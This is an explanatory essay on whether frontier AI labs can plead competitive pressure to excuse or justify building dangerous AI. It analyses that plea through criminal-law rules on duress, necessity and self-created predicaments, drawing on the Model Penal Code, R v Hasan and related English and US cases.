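# Self-created predicaments and prior fault as limits on the AI race excuse

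## What is the AI race excuse, and what is prior fault?

The AI race excuse is the claim that a developer is justified, or at least not to blame, in building dangerous artificial intelligence because rivals would otherwise build it first. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other "frontier" labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that such systems could escape human control or help people carry out cyberattacks and bioterrorism. They still build these systems, and they give competition from rivals as a large part of the reason. A witness before Canadian parliamentarians summarized the labs' reasoning in testimony on openparliament.ca: "If we don't do it, somebody else will."

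Prior fault is culpable conduct, before the act in question, that helped to create the situation a person now pleads as an excuse, or that exposed him to it. Criminal courts often deal with it, as when a man says he robbed a shop because a gang threatened him, but he had joined the gang by choice. Many legal systems then limit the defence he would otherwise have had. Critics of the AI labs have a similar complaint. Most of it appears in the headline of Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, from September 2026. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), induces others to race as well.

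### Justification and excuse

In the phrase "race excuse", the word "excuse" has its everyday meaning of any reason for letting someone off. Criminal lawyers use the word more narrowly and distinguish an excuse from a justification. A defendant who offers a justification claims that the act was right or permitted in the circumstances, while one who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong and denies only being to blame for it.

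The law professor Eugene Milhizer (2004), in *Justification and Excuse*, illustrates the difference with an example. A mother is justified if she breaks into a hardware store for tools to free her son from a burning house, but excused if she robs the store because her son's kidnapper demands it.

Necessity, also called choice of evils, is the standard legal example of a justification. It protects a person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a driver who goes through a red light to get a choking child to hospital. Duress, the standard example of an excuse, protects a person who commits a crime because of a threat that a reasonably firm person could not have resisted, such as a bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun at her head. H2O's *Duress*, a chapter of an open criminal-law casebook, classifies the two defences in the same way.

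An excuse can succeed where a lesser-evil argument would fail. The mother in Milhizer's example might be excused even for maiming an innocent stranger more severely than the kidnapper threatened to maim her child. That outcome is worse, but the defence rests on what one can fairly expect of a parent in her position.

Courts often blur the distinction between justification and excuse, as the United States Supreme Court remarked in 1980, and some scholars doubt that anyone can draw it systematically. It still matters for the race excuse, because other people may copy a justified act and help with it, whereas an excused act remains a wrong that they have reason to prevent. A lab that claims justification also has to show that its racing leaves the world better off than its restraint would have. A lab that claims an excuse doesn't have to show this, but it has to admit that it did something wrong.

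### Racing as the lesser evil

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has stated the justification form of the excuse several times. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (reviewed for Fortune in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), he claimed that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but still wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was arguing for a legal speed limit on AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still described a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must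 not build AI first.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a more general version of the argument. They wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it could work, but that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that other people's AI will be dangerous and that defenders will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect infrastructure against it. He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

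The argument goes roughly as follows. Somebody will build these systems whatever any one lab does. How dangerous they are depends on who builds them and how. This lab is more careful than those that would take its place. So the world is safer with this lab in the lead, even though its own work carries some danger.

The excuse depends mostly on its third step, in which each lab compares itself favourably with the others. Amodei supports his comparison with an argument that a careful company at the front can improve the others' practices, because recruits and customers reward good practice and competitors then copy it. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He also grants that being ahead "accelerates the field", which matters for prior fault because a careful lab may then add to the pressure it cites.

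### Pressure that no company could resist

Pure examples of the excuse form are harder to find. Favaro and Clark come close when they warn that, until the world has some way to coordinate, labs and states will face hard choices about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". A month later 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for shared standards so that more cautious labs do not end up at a disadvantage, and noted that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

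These people describe the pressure to ask governments for help, which is reasonable. None of them says "we did wrong, but nobody could have done otherwise". That excuse is a reconstruction of what their description would amount to if a lab used it to answer for a particular dangerous step.

As a claim of duress, the AI race excuse conflicts with the labs' own words. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by a single lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one. If a lab can pause immediately, the pressure on it is not irresistible. The remark does support the excuse as a justification, because it suggests that pausing alone would do little good. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the July statement, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is "willing" to stop unilaterally. But duress requires something close to being unable to stop,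 which is much stronger than being unwilling.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The comparison explains why a lab feels driven to race, but it doesn't show that racing is the lesser evil, because every defection makes the joint result worse. To justify racing on the basis of this dilemma, a lab has to add that the players differ and that it is the safer one to have in front.

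The labs' financial motives also complicate the excuse, because a person acts under duress only if the threat is why he acts. The Canadian witness listed "the desire to make tons of money" among those motives. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported in June 2026 that both companies had published warnings and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing within about two weeks. The article allows for a charitable reading, in which the labs build fast, warn loudly and hope that regulation will bind everyone. That reading and the financial one may both be partly true, but the law does not treat an incentive, such as the hope of a large gain, as a threat.

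### Recklessness and the rest of the scale

The labs' own leaders accept limits on the race excuse. Pachocki wrote that the need for defensive systems must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Amodei wrote in September that building the technology too fast "is reckless". The dispute is therefore over how much danger a lab may create because it has rivals, and the legal meaning of recklessness helps answer that question.

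The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code, a model statute, in 1962, and many US states have drawn on it. The code ranks four states of mind from most to least culpable. An example involving a ball and a neighbour's greenhouse shows how they differ.

| Level | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person aims at the harm | He throws the ball in order to break the glass |
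| Knowledge | He does not aim at the harm but is practically certain of it | He throws at a cat in front of the glass, sure that the ball will go on through |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He sees that a game of catch could easily break the glass and plays on |
| Negligence | He fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | He plays catch there and never thinks about the glass |

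A lab that has published essays about the dangers of its products can hardly say later that it was unaware of those dangers. Some of its staff are blunter than the essays. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he also believes Anthropic is trying its best.

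Negligence, then, mostly doesn't apply to present-day conduct. A lab that takes a dangerous step is either reckless or running a risk it can justify. The lesser-evil argument still matters because recklessness requires an "unjustifiable" risk, so a lab that wins that argument was not reckless.

### Lab A and Lab B

A simple case separates the questions. At time 1, a group founds Lab B because Lab A exists. Their motive may be safety, profit or both. At time 2, Lab A is about to release a new model, and Lab B skips a safety test to avoid falling behind.

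Setting up Lab B is the entry, a term that also covers joining or funding a lab. Skipping the test is the racing act. Lab B can defend that act with either form of the plea. It can say that the less careful Lab A would otherwise have taken the lead, with worse results for everyone, or that no reasonable company in its position would have held out while losing customers, staff and investors. The question of prior fault is how the entry at time 1 affects the plea Lab B makes at time 2.

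Lab B's entry into the race may not weaken its excuse, because entry is a prior fault only if it was culpable, and founding a company because another exists is ordinary commercial behavior. The scale of culpability also applies at time 1, when Lab B was founded. Founders who wanted a race because it would attract investors are the most culpable. Founders who foresaw that Lab A would speed up in response and went ahead were reckless, unless the expected good of having Lab B in the field justified the risk. Founders who never considered Lab A's response were negligent at most, and perhaps not even that if few people at the time would have considered it.

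If Lab B was culpable for entering the race, one possible consequence is forfeiture, where it loses the defence it would otherwise have had for skipping the test. The alternative is liability for causing the conditions, where Lab B keeps that defence but answers separately for having entered.

The choice between them is not obvious. Suppose a camper carelessly leaves a fire burning and then has to tear down a farmer's fence to stop it spreading. Tearing down the fence is the right thing to do, whoever lit the fire, so it would be odd to punish him for it, but it would be just as odd to excuse him for leaving the fire burning.

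### Where the legal analogy stops

The legal defences do not literally apply to competitive pressure, because it is not a threat of unlawful force. The English jurist Glanville Williams, whom Milhizer quotes, described duress as necessity "created by the illegal conduct of another". Lab A's product launch is legal and threatens Lab B with lost revenue, whereas duress in English law requires a threat of death or serious injury.

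Necessity comes somewhat closer, since it requires no threat. But courts generally require that the harm be imminent and that there be no lawful way to avoid it, and a disaster that a rival might cause at some unknown date fits those requirements poorly. A more basic problem is that these are defences to criminal charges, and skipping a safety test may break no law. No known court decision applies the rules on prior fault to an AI race, so anyone who applies them there is arguing by analogy.

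The law is useful here because its reasoning about blame has been tested far more than moral argument about AI labs has. With people's liberty at stake, judges and drafters have had to decide how to treat someone whose own earlier actions left him with no good option. They have disagreed in print about the reasons and revised the rules when cases came out badly.

If courts deny the excuse of duress to a man threatened with a gun because he chose to associate with gunmen, a business that faced a drop in market share can hardly expect more lenient treatment when it claims the pressure was too great. This argument doesn't apply to the lesser-evil plea, which never depended on how frightened anyone was. Some of the law's strictness may also come from concerns specific to criminal courts, such as how easily gang members could invent threats after the fact. A rule based on such a concern is weak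 evidence about what Lab B deserves.

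## How does the Model Penal Code treat self-created duress and emergencies?

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who recklessly exposes himself to threats loses the defence of duress altogether. But someone who recklessly causes an emergency loses the defence of necessity only where recklessness is enough to convict him, so he can still raise it against a charge of intentional crime.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, wrote the Code as a proposal to legislatures, so it is not itself the law of any state. In the foreword to an official edition, the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), its chief drafter Herbert Wechsler listed thirty-four state codes that it had influenced, though some states took far more from it than others. But *Codifying Necessity* (Hoffheimer, 2007) found that the federal government and most states had refused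 to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the rest had added significant restrictions. The Code's rule on self-created emergencies is therefore better evidence of what careful drafters thought fair than of what American courts do.

### Walking into a threat

The duress defence in § 2.09 covers unlawful force as well as threats of it. Under § 2.09(2), a person loses the defence if he recklessly placed himself in a situation where duress was "probable". If he was merely negligent in doing so, he loses it only for offences for which negligence is enough.

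Suppose a man takes a job driving for people he knows to be armed robbers, and one day they order him at gunpoint to hold up a shop. He was reckless about being threatened when he took the job, so he cannot plead duress to the robbery, even though robbery is a crime of intent and he had no intention of robbing anyone when he took the job. If he should have realised what his employers were but didn't, he was only negligent and can plead duress to the robbery. But if he also kills a pedestrian by driving too fast on their orders, he cannot plead duress to a charge of negligent homicide.

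The drafters knew that they were allowing courts to convict a merely reckless person of an intentional crime. They thought this acceptable because duress is an exceptional defence, and because the rule would mainly affect people who get involved in crime, for whom "too fine a line need not be drawn". The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland quoted their explanation in *Williams v. State* (1994).

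Marvin Williams, for example, had borrowed money from the brother of a reputed drug dealer and made drug runs to New York to help repay it. By his own account, three former members of the dealer's organisation then abducted him and threatened to kill him unless he told them where the dealer kept his drugs. He didn't know, so he led them to a clergyman's apartment, told them the drugs were there and pretended to help with the search. The trial judge convicted him of attempted armed robbery, among other offences.

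Maryland had no statute on duress. The appeal judges surveyed the law elsewhere, adopted the Code's rule on recklessness and upheld the convictions. They reasoned that Williams had worked for the dealer voluntarily, and that was how his abductors knew of him.

The judges' reasoning is looser than the rule they adopted. Under the Code, a defendant loses the defence for recklessness only if duress was probable and he consciously disregarded that risk. The judges called Williams reckless, but they relied heavily on their view that the abduction "would not have occurred but for" his link with the organisation. That may be true even of someone who had no reason to expect a kidnapping by his creditor's former associates.

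The Court of Appeals of Maryland, the state's highest court, later loosened the rule itself in *Darwin Naum Monroy Madrid v. State of Maryland* (2021). The case concerned a sixteen-year-old who killed one man and tried to kill another on orders from the gang MS-13. The judges rejected his plea of duress because he faced no immediate threat. They added that he would have lost the defence anyway because it was "reasonably foreseeable" that a member of such a gang would come under coercion, which is a looser test than whether coercion was probable.

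The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania was more demanding in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Richard DeMarco* (2002), which considered the state's copy of § 2.09. DeMarco lived with his sister and her boyfriend, Frank Larwa, and had backed up Larwa's false story that another man had vandalised Larwa's cars. He later said that Larwa had shot him with a BB gun and choked him to make him lie. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, partly because he thought DeMarco had been reckless to live with Larwa.

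The justices ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether DeMarco had been reckless. They held that recklessness is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do in the defendant's situation. DeMarco had seizures and an intellectual disability, and he had no transport and not enough money to move out.

### Starting the fire

The choice of evils section, § 3.02, is broader than the traditional necessity defence. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) notes that the harm need not be imminent and that economic harm can count.

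The law professor Paul Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, tests the section on an accidental forest fire. A spark from a camper's defective muffler starts a fire that threatens a town. The driver burns a field to stop the fire from spreading, which is arson but saves the town.

Under § 3.02(2), the driver's fault in starting the fire removes his defence only for offences that require no more than that level of fault. If he knew that the muffler threw off sparks and ignored the danger, he was reckless. He keeps his defence to arson, an intentional crime, but loses it for crimes that require only recklessness, such as criminal mischief. If he carelessly failed to notice the defect, he loses the defence only for offences of negligence. The drafters explained, in a comment that Robinson quotes, that they did not want courts to convict someone of an intentional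 crime when his fault was only recklessness or negligence.

| | Duress, § 2.09(2) | Choice of evils, § 3.02(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of defence | Excuse | Justification |
| Earlier fault that counts | Placing oneself where duress is probable | Bringing about the situation that requires the choice |
| If the person was reckless | He loses the defence for every offence | He loses it only for offences that recklessness is enough to prove |
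| If the person was negligent | He loses it only for offences that negligence is enough to prove | He loses it only for offences that negligence is enough to prove |

The sections differ only in how they treat the reckless person, and the Code is harder on the robbers' driver than on the man with the muffler. This seems odd at first, because the man with the muffler created a new danger by starting the fire, while the driver only put himself within reach of people who were already dangerous.

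The explanation is probably what each of them does next. Everyone has reason to want the field burnt, including those who blame the man for the fire. If he were certain to lose his defence to arson, he would be better off driving away and letting the town burn. Nobody has a similar reason to want the robbers' driver to hold up the shop.

His defence depends on sympathy for someone under extreme pressure. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-231*, which covers that state's version of the duress section, bases the defence on the idea that the law should not condemn "that which most persons would do in similar circumstances". Although most people would obey a man with a gun, they would also have turned down the job.

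### Which link in the chain?

Robinson considers both provisions badly drafted. His chief complaint about § 3.02(2) is that it requires the driver to be reckless or negligent "in bringing about the situation" without specifying which part of the situation. The events leading to the burnt field form a chain:

1. The camper has a defective muffler.
2. The muffler throws off a spark.
3. The spark starts a forest fire.
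4. The fire threatens a town.
5. The threat is serious enough to justify burning the field.

A driver can know his muffler needs repair and have no idea what that will lead to. The Code's text is consistent with requiring fault only about the muffler, or about the whole chain of events. On the first reading, a driver who puts off the repair loses part of his defence because of a catastrophe he never imagined. On the second, few people will ever lose any of the defence.

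Section 2.09(2) has a similar gap. A person may recklessly risk being threatened without risking that anyone will force him to hurt a third party. Robinson imagines someone who enters a coercive situation to help a relative held hostage and is then forced to commit a robbery. The Code's definition of recklessness partly meets this objection, because the risk must be "unjustifiable" and a rescue may well justify it. But it doesn't help a gambler who borrowed from violent men expecting, at worst, a beating. Robinson would ask how culpable such a person was as to the later crime when he got into the situation.

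Another complaint is that Section 3.02(2) covers only people who create an emergency recklessly or negligently, not those who do so on purpose. Read literally, it allows an arsonist who deliberately lights the forest fire to keep his full defence for burning the field, while the man with the bad muffler loses part of his.

One possible reply relies on § 2.02(5) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which proof that someone acted purposely also counts as proof of recklessness or negligence where either is an element of an offence. The Code defines an element broadly enough to include conduct that defeats a justification. Robinson doubts that the drafters meant this rule to apply. If they had, he argues, they could have written "negligent" alone, because the rule would have covered the higher levels of fault.

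That argument is weaker than it looks, because § 3.02(2) needs both "reckless" and "negligent" to match each level of fault with its own level of offence. But even the more favourable reading has a strange result. The arsonist would lose his defence only for crimes of recklessness and negligence, and could still claim that he was justified in burning the field intentionally, though he would remain guilty of burning the forest.

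Robinson also objects that section 3.02(2) refers to offences that "recklessness suffices" to prove, as if each offence required only one state of mind. One of the Code's main achievements was to recognise that a single offence may require different states of mind for different elements, such as knowledge of one fact and negligence about another.

### Simpler and harsher rules in the states

Several states have simpler rules on self-created emergencies. Colorado's statute, one of those Robinson surveyed in 1985, allowed the defence only if the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor". Under that rule, a driver who had just had his camper serviced and could not have known that the muffler was faulty would still have no defence to arson. Robinson argued that even if courts would read a requirement of fault into those words, a statute that judges have to rewrite is a bad statute.

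New York, Delaware, Illinois and Missouri required instead that the situation arise without the person's fault or blame. The Delaware section, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification*, includes the words "through no fault of the defendant". This rule protects the driver who had his camper serviced, but it treats all drivers at fault alike, so one who carelessly missed the defect would face the same arson conviction as one who started the forest fire on purpose.

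Other states stayed closer to the Code. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes follows it almost word for word but adds that the harm must be imminent. Maine's duress statute and the *Competing Harms* section of the Maine Revised Statutes both match the level of fault to the level of offence. New Jersey's duress statute has the same two levels as § 2.09(2), though duress can only reduce murder to manslaughter.

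Some states reversed the Code's order of severity, making a justification (necessity) easier to lose than an excuse (duress). In Robinson's survey, defendants in Colorado, New York, Delaware and Missouri lost duress only if they had been at least reckless, but could lose necessity through negligence. In Colorado, even blameless conduct was enough to lose necessity. The Code's order still has the better argument, because denying necessity to a careless driver gives him a reason to let the town burn.

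### What Lab B would have to answer for

Lab B is the imaginary company that was founded because Lab A existed and later skipped a safety test to keep up. Neither the Code's duress section nor section 3.02 was written for such a case. The Carolina Academic Press textbook reports that the drafters' commentary rejects threats to property or reputation as too weak for duress. Section 3.02 fits more easily because it covers economic harm and doesn't require imminent danger. The analogy assumes that skipping the test was an offence and that competitive pressure could amount to duress.

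Under § 2.07 of the Code, a company can be liable for crimes that its board or senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. But Lab B could not have placed itself in any situation before it existed, so if the fault lies in founding the lab, it belongs first to the founders.

A later decision by Lab B's own board would be easier to attribute to the company. The board might have chosen to train frontier models when it could have studied other companies' models, or accepted investment on terms that required it to keep pace with Lab A. Under the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's approach, a court would judge that choice by the alternatives open to the people who made it. DeMarco could not afford to move out, but founders with good job offers and willing investors usually have other options.

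Section 2.09(2) then requires that duress was probable. Expecting competition, as any new company does, is not enough. The founders or directors must have known of a substantial risk of pressure so strong that a reasonably firm company would give in to it. If they expected a hard contest but sincerely believed that their safety rules would survive it, they were not reckless, though they may have been negligent in believing this. Under Maryland's looser standard, such pressure need only have been reasonably foreseeable. Robinson's criticism suggests a stricter standard, under which they would need to have foreseen that Lab B might skip a test like this one.

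Even founders who saw the pressure coming were not reckless if a careful Lab B promised enough good to justify the risk.

If the entry was reckless, Lab B loses its excuse for everything it does under pressure, including deliberate wrongs such as lying to a regulator about the test. If the entry was only negligent, Lab B keeps the excuse for the lie and for knowingly running the risk, but loses it for careless wrongs, such as failing to notice a danger that a competent developer would have seen.

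The lesser-evil plea raises a different question, because § 3.02(2) applies to someone who brings about the emergency. If Lab A, which was already there, would have released the same model on the same day without Lab B, then Lab B did not create the dangerous situation it entered. But if Lab A hurried because a competitor had appeared, Lab B helped bring about the emergency. Under Colorado's wording, Lab B might then lose the defence even if its founders had done nothing wrong.

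Lab B can also lose the plea if it was reckless or negligent in judging whether its act was necessary, because Section 3.02(2) applies to that fault too. A lab that claims its rivals are less careful without having looked into how they work risks losing the plea on this ground, even if it did nothing wrong in its founding.

Under § 3.02(2), a reckless founder keeps the defence against charges of intentional crime but loses it against charges of recklessness. Unlike the man with the camper, who meant to burn the field, Lab B doesn't mean to hurt anyone. It runs a risk that its model is dangerous, so the natural charge against it is recklessness. If Lab B entered the race recklessly and so helped to cause the emergency, it would keep the defence only for deliberate breaches, such as knowingly violating a law that required the test. It would therefore lose most of its justification as well as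 its excuse.

Lab B could still reply that section 3.02(2) removes a defence but doesn't change the definition of recklessness, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was unjustifiable. If skipping the test was the lesser evil, the blame would fall on the entry instead. The Carolina Academic Press textbook takes a similar view of a man who recklessly starts a fire and then burns someone's property to stop it. He is justified in burning the property, but prosecutors can charge him with a crime of recklessness because he started the fire.

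The total loss of the excuse under § 2.09(2) is harder to defend when applied to an AI lab. The drafters accepted a blunt rule because they expected it to affect people who had become involved with criminals. Founding a company is lawful, and the founders may have had good motives, so a finer distinction is justified here. Anyone who borrows from the Code to judge the labs has better reason to apply the graded rule of § 3.02(2) to both pleas. They should also fill the gap that Robinson found, so that founders who wanted a race aren't treated more leniently than founders who only risked one.

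## What did R v Hasan decide about foreseeable compulsion?

In England and Wales, a person loses the defence of duress if he chose to associate with criminals and ought to have foreseen that they might threaten him with violence. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, set this rule in R v Hasan in 2005. This rule is harsher than the Model Penal Code's, because someone who never noticed the risk can still lose the defence to any crime.

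### The driver, the boyfriend and the safe

The House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) gives the facts mostly as Hasan told them. He worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. In the summer of 1999 she began a relationship with Frank Sullivan, who had a reputation for violence and drug dealing. That August, Hasan took a prostitute to a house in Croydon, where the client had changed his mind but paid a cancellation fee. Hasan noticed that the client had a safe and told Taeger about it in front of Sullivan.

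Hasan stopped working for Taeger that autumn after a row, but she kept renting a flat from him. Around Christmas, Sullivan visited Hasan, talked about a cocaine deal, boasted of having killed people and offered to show him a body in the boot of a car.

By Hasan's account, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home in January 2000. Sullivan told him to get the money from the safe, or he and his family would be harmed. The other man, who said he had a gun, drove Hasan to the house and gave him a knife. Hasan broke in but could not open the safe or carry it away.

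Prosecutors charged him with aggravated burglary for both visits. The jury acquitted him of the first charge. He admitted the second break-in but pleaded duress, and the trial judge gave the jury four questions:

1. Did threats that he genuinely believed force him to act as he did?
2. Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same?
3. Could he have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family?
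4. Did he voluntarily put himself in a position in which he knew he was likely to be threatened?

The prosecution had to win on only one of these questions. The jury convicted Hasan, and the judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Nobody knows which question decided the case, and the jurors may simply have disbelieved Hasan. Sullivan's brother called him a fantasist, although the police did find a body in the car.

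### Two appeals

In *Z, R v* (2003), which refers to Hasan only as Z, three Court of Appeal judges quashed the conviction after finding three errors. The prosecution should not have used what Hasan had told the police in confidence about the dead man. The third question could only confuse the jury, because nobody had suggested that Hasan could have escaped or gone to the police. The fourth question was incomplete, because the trial judge should have asked whether Hasan knew he was likely to face threats to commit a crime of the type charged.

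The judges illustrated the last point with a pickpocket who might expect his gang to use violence to keep him picking pockets. If the gang unexpectedly forced him to commit an armed robbery, the judges saw no reason of principle why he should lose his defence to the robbery. Hasan wanted to argue similarly that working around a prostitution business might expose him to some pressure, but not to pressure to commit aggravated burglary.

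The House of Lords rejected all three criticisms and restored the conviction. *R v HASAN (2005)*, a note by the solicitors' association LCCSA, records the judges' reasoning on the first. They held that a statement the speaker meant to be harmless is not a confession, even if it damages him later at trial, so the special rules for confessions do not apply to it. On the fourth question, Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion on duress, held that the trial judge had not misdirected the jury.

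### What a defendant has to foresee

Under Lord Bingham's rule, a defendant who voluntarily became or remained associated with people engaged in criminal activity cannot plead duress to anything they later forced him to do if he knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that they or their associates might use compulsion against him. "Remained" covers someone who joined innocently and stayed after learning more, which could matter for the staff of an AI lab.

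Earlier judges had been more generous to defendants. In *Fitzpatrick* (1977), a Northern Irish court denied the defence to people who voluntarily join a group with criminal aims and coercive methods. According to *Defences* (2018), the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, this applied even to a member who wanted to leave. In *Regina v Sharpe* (1987), usually spelled Sharp, Lord Lane applied the same principle to a member of a robbery gang, but specified that the man must have known the gang might press him to commit an offence.

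Joining a criminal group did not always rule out a defence of duress. In *Regina v Shepherd*, from the same year, the appeal judges quashed a shoplifter's conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had accepted the risk of violence merely by joining a shoplifting gang.

The courts then disagreed about people in debt to drug dealers. The defendants in *Regina v Baker and Ward* (1999) dealt in cannabis and had not paid for a £10,000 supply. They robbed a superstore and said their creditors had ordered it. The appeal judges quashed their convictions because the jury should have considered whether the defendants knew their creditors might force them into that type of crime. But in *Heath*, later that year, and *Harmer*, in 2001, the judges upheld the convictions of drug users who had carried drugs for suppliers they owed money to. It was enough that each had knowingly exposed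 himself to violence.

| Case | What the defendant had to foresee | Whose foresight counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp (1987) | Pressure to commit an offence | His own |
| Baker and Ward (1999) | Violence to make him commit the type of crime charged | His own |
| Heath (1999), Harmer (2001) | Violence for any purpose | His own |
| Hasan (2005) | Violence for any purpose | His own, or that of a reasonable person who knew what he knew |

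Lord Bingham sided with Heath and Harmer and held that Baker and Ward was wrong. He reasoned that the defendant has surrendered his will to someone else, so it should not matter how that person exploits him. This reasoning fits a gang member better than an addict. The criminal-law scholar Sir John Smith, whom the Court of Appeal quoted, had objected that a debtor may expect a dealer to use violence to collect the money without expecting him to demand a crime.

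The other choice, between what the defendant foresaw and what he ought to have foreseen, was newer. Lord Bingham doubted that it would often matter, because a jury that thought the danger obvious to anyone who mixed with known criminals would probably not believe a defendant who said he had missed it. But he had to choose, and he adopted the objective test because he thought the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals.

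The House of Lords set a stricter test than it needed to uphold Hasan's conviction. The trial judge had asked what Hasan knew and whether threats were likely, and the House of Lords approved that wording.

### Baroness Hale's objection

Baroness Hale, one of the five judges, would have kept the defence for people who could foresee violence but could not foresee that anyone would use it to make them commit crimes. Her example was a battered wife who knows that her husband may force her to cook and clean, but who may have no reason to expect him to force her to shoplift. Hale also doubted that the rule should apply to people tied to the threatener by marriage or family, because they had not joined him for criminal purposes.

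Her concern reflects a real pattern. In *Victim-Survivors’ Offending & Fairness*, Tolmie, Norton and colleagues describe how violent men coerce women into taking part in their offences or taking the blame for them. Hasan's lawyer had similarly argued in the Court of Appeal that a woman should not lose the defence just because she has a violent partner.

Lord Bingham answered that it is hard to imagine anyone being coerced into acting lawfully, but Hale's example of housework seems to refute this. A better answer is that the rule covers only people who associate "voluntarily" with others "engaged in criminal activity". A wife who is too frightened to leave arguably does not stay voluntarily, and a man who is violent only at home is not a gangster. But Hale's colleagues did not add an exception to the rule for such women, and a writer in Family Law later called this a missed opportunity.

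### How later courts have used the rule

The Court of Appeal weakened the second of those protections three years later, in *Ali, R. v* (2008). Israr Ali had helped to steal a car during a test drive while an accomplice held a knife to the salesman's throat. He said that a violent friend, Bilal Hussein, had forced him to do it, and that he had not known Hussein was a criminal when they became friends. Ali's family disapproved of Hussein, but only because Hussein had no job.

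The trial judge had told the jury that Ali could not plead duress if he had joined "very bad company" from whom he could foresee threats. Ali's lawyer argued that the judge should have told the jury to consider whether Ali knew that Hussein was involved in crime. Lord Justice Dyson disagreed. He held that the test is whether the defendant foresaw or should have foreseen "compulsion by threats of violence", whether or not the person making the threats is involved in crime. He added that people who make such threats are almost always criminals.

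Dyson's reading makes sense as a judgment of blame, since a person who exposes himself to foreseeable violence takes the same risk whatever the violent man does for a living. But it extends the rule beyond Lord Bingham's stated policy, which was about known criminals. It also strengthens Hale's objection, because a husband's violence may be foreseeable even if he has no connection with crime outside the home.

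The facts of *R v Brandford & Ors* (2016), a Court of Appeal case, were closer to her example. Olivia Brandford was eighteen when the police found her with 121 wraps of crack cocaine and heroin inside her body. She was carrying them for her boyfriend, Dean Alford, who had told her the night before that people would hurt him if he didn't deliver the drugs. She knew he had a conviction for drug dealing, and she had encouraged him to give up crime.

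The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, mainly because Brandford had heard of the threats only from Alford. The appeal judges held that a threat passed on by someone else can still count, but they upheld her conviction because the danger was not immediate, as she had had time to go to the police, and because of her voluntary association with Alford. Over eight months, Alford had been pepper-sprayed, a friend of his had been murdered, and Alford had been stabbed in the street. The judges reasoned that if these events had not frightened her much, fear did not compel her to carry the drugs, and if they had, she should have seen that staying with him exposed her to coercion.

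That reasoning is harsh on someone whose association was a love affair. The judges accepted that she was Alford's dupe or had acted under some pressure from him, and cut her sentence from 28 months to 21. They did not take up Hale's suggestion that close relationships call for different treatment. But the lack of immediate danger was already enough to defeat her plea, so Brandford is a weaker precedent on relationships than it first appears.

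The Court of Appeal's *Lal, R. v* (2009) shows a limit on how judges may use the rule to withdraw the defence. A deaf heroin user said that his dealers, who had stabbed him years before, had forced him to break into a car. The trial judge decided that he should have foreseen the compulsion and withdrew the defence, so he pleaded guilty. The appeal judges quashed the conviction. The prosecution conceded that a jury could reasonably have decided the point differently, and the lawyers had been given no chance to argue about withdrawing the defence. The justices in Pennsylvania had likewise insisted that a jury should decide whether DeMarco was reckless.

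These later cases applied Hasan without narrowing it. The judges in Brandford called the basic rule on voluntary association settled law. LawTeacher's *R v Hasan*, a student guide updated in March 2026, still presents the 2005 decision as current.

### "Probable" and "may"

The Model Penal Code takes away the whole defence only if the defendant consciously disregarded a risk and duress was probable. Hasan requires neither, because it is enough that the defendant ought to have known that compulsion might follow.

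If the man in the earlier example who drives for armed robbers should have realised what his employers were but didn't, he can plead duress to the robbery under the Code but not in England. If he knows who they are and thinks there is a small chance that they will threaten him, he could argue under the Code that duress was not probable, but in England a foreseeable possibility would be enough to defeat the defence.

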